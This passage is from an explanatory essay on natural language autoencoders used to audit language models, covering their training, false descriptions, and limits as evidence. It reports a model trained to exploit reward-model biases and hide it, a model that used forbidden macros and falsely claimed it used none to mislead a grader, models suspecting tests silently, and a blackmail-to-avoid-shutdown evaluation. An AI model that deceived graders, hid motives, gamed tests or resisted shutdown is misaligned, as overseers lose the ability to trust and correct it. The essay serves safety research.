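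share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0.

This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while their scores improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on Claude's summaries of ordinary text, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8. To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, they paraphrased them and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor relies mostly on what the words mean.

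The method helped to explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. The researchers already knew about the fault but not its cause. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language well before the reply began, and in one case they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to guess that some training examples combined a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they then found examples of this kind.

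Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also returns to the game with the hidden objective, using a model with a similar one. This model had been trained on fake documents saying that the programs that scored its answers during training had 52 strange biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes. It tried to satisfy those biases and to hide that it was doing so. The paper reports that auditing agents with the new tool found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without seeing any training data, compared with less than 3 percent for agents with other tools, including sparse autoencoders. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the tool's description of the model's activations referred to known biases of the scoring programs.

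That is a clear improvement, although the agents still failed in more than five attempts out of six. The result also depended on the layer, and a verbaliser trained on a later one described individual preferences but not the motive behind them. Because the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, it had already been trained on the fake documents, so parts of its descriptions could have come from that training instead of the activation. Auditors of a real model could use the same method, but they couldn't be sure that the activation contained everything in the description. Agents that could search the fake documents directly usually found the answer almost at once, and the new tool didn't improve their results further.

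### When a fluent description is wrong

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are right more often than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked against the text in the way that claims about the text can.

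Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is correct, because a wrong description can still identify the activation. Suppose a layer had only two activations, one for French text and one for English. If the verbaliser wrote "poetry" for the first and "law" for the second, the reconstructor could still learn to restore both exactly. The initial training on summaries makes such large errors unlikely, but smaller ones can survive in the same way. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions from a similar method picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

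*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces invented claims partly to the reconstructor, which has to make a single guess at the activation from its description. For example, one description might mean that a feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and another that it is 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise equally likely to be +2 or −2. The best single guess is 0 for both, with an average squared error of 1, so training can't favour the more accurate description. The paper's reconstructor instead predicts the whole range of activations that a description allows. In three families of open models, this curbed the growth of invented claims during training.

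In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims and improved results on auditing tasks, partly by letting the verbaliser use several layers and positions at once. They also found that results on every test improved early in training, but results on some auditing tests got worse if training went on for long, so a better reconstruction does not guarantee a more useful description.

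### How often a model suspects a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than it otherwise would. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, partly to check whether the models suspected they were being tested without saying so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce an example from the Mythos system card. In a training task, the model was instructed not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The model gave no reason for the line in its written output, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned a presumed grader and presented the line as a way to mislead that grader.

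To estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspects a test, the researchers took 16 evaluations from Anthropic's system cards. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions suggested that the model knew it was being tested. Anthropic reports counting 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, though the model never voiced a suspicion there, 26 percent from a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1 percent from real conversations with users. The share exceeded 5 percent in ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never said that it suspected a test.

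The percentages depend heavily on the rule that a transcript counts if even one of its 50 descriptions suggests a test. If one description in a thousand falsely suggested a test, about 5 percent of transcripts would count by accident. The low rate for real conversations makes it unlikely that errors explain the higher figures, but the researchers say the readings are suitable only for comparisons. A reading of 20 percent doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test a fifth of the time.

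As expected, the readings rose in all six evaluations where the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested, and fell when they steered it the other way. In all 11 evaluations where they rewrote prompts to look more realistic, the readings fell or stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that a linear probe, or asking the model afterwards, might also track its suspicion that it is being tested.

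The opposite happened in one evaluation, in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Suspicion of a test appeared more often in the model's responses than in the descriptions. This is partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a brief remark in a long response. But even the descriptions of tokens next to such a remark showed no suspicion. A low rate of suspicion in the descriptions is therefore not good evidence that a model mistakes a test for a real situation.

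### What a clean audit is worth

Researchers have repeatedly detected known properties of models, most reliably with linear probes. They have also discovered unknown ones, including the hidden objective and the faulty training data behind the replies in Russian. Nobody has shown that an audit can rule out a flaw in a large language model.

An audit that finds nothing does not rule out a hidden motive. Suppose one model in ten has such a motive, and an audit detects 12 percent of these motives and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has one falls from 10 percent to 8.9 percent. If the audit detects half of them, the chance falls to 5.3 percent. These success rates come from motives that researchers had planted, and no one knows the rate for motives that arise on their own. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among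 the risks of interpretability.

Anthropic has designed a blind test of its own pre-release audit that addresses part of this problem. A human auditor and an AI agent examine three models trained to sabotage their users' work and two harmless ones, without knowing which are which. The harmless models are needed because an audit that flagged every model would catch all the sabotaging ones. But the sabotaging models were not trained to hide what they do, so even a perfect result would reveal little about whether the audit would catch a model that hides its sabotage.

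### Usefulness as a measure of progress

Smith and colleagues chose their test on the principle that if autoencoders are ever going to serve ambitious goals, they should make something new possible today. One reply is that usefulness today is a poor measure of scientific progress. A practical test compares a method with its alternatives, and an alternative can do better even when the method's explanation is true. For the XOR network, a table of the four inputs and outputs predicts the results as well as a correct account of what each neuron does, and is easier to make. So when a probe or a well-written prompt outperforms an interpretability method, that doesn't show the method's explanation was false.

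Marks accepts much of DeepMind's principle but disputes the choice of test. He thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, even vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. That may be too strict, since some explanations could be worth little until they are nearly complete. But never counting practical failures would protect any research programme from criticism. The account of modular addition had no practical use, but it implied which changes would break the network, so the researchers could have found that it was wrong.

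An explanation should also work better than a table in cases the table doesn't cover, such as XOR inputs between 0 and 1. In the jailbreak test, DeepMind's researchers used unfamiliar prompts because they expected the autoencoders to have an advantage there, but the probe did better. This is stronger evidence against the autoencoders than a worse score on familiar prompts would be. The researchers acknowledge that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary of those concepts could have done worse than the probe.
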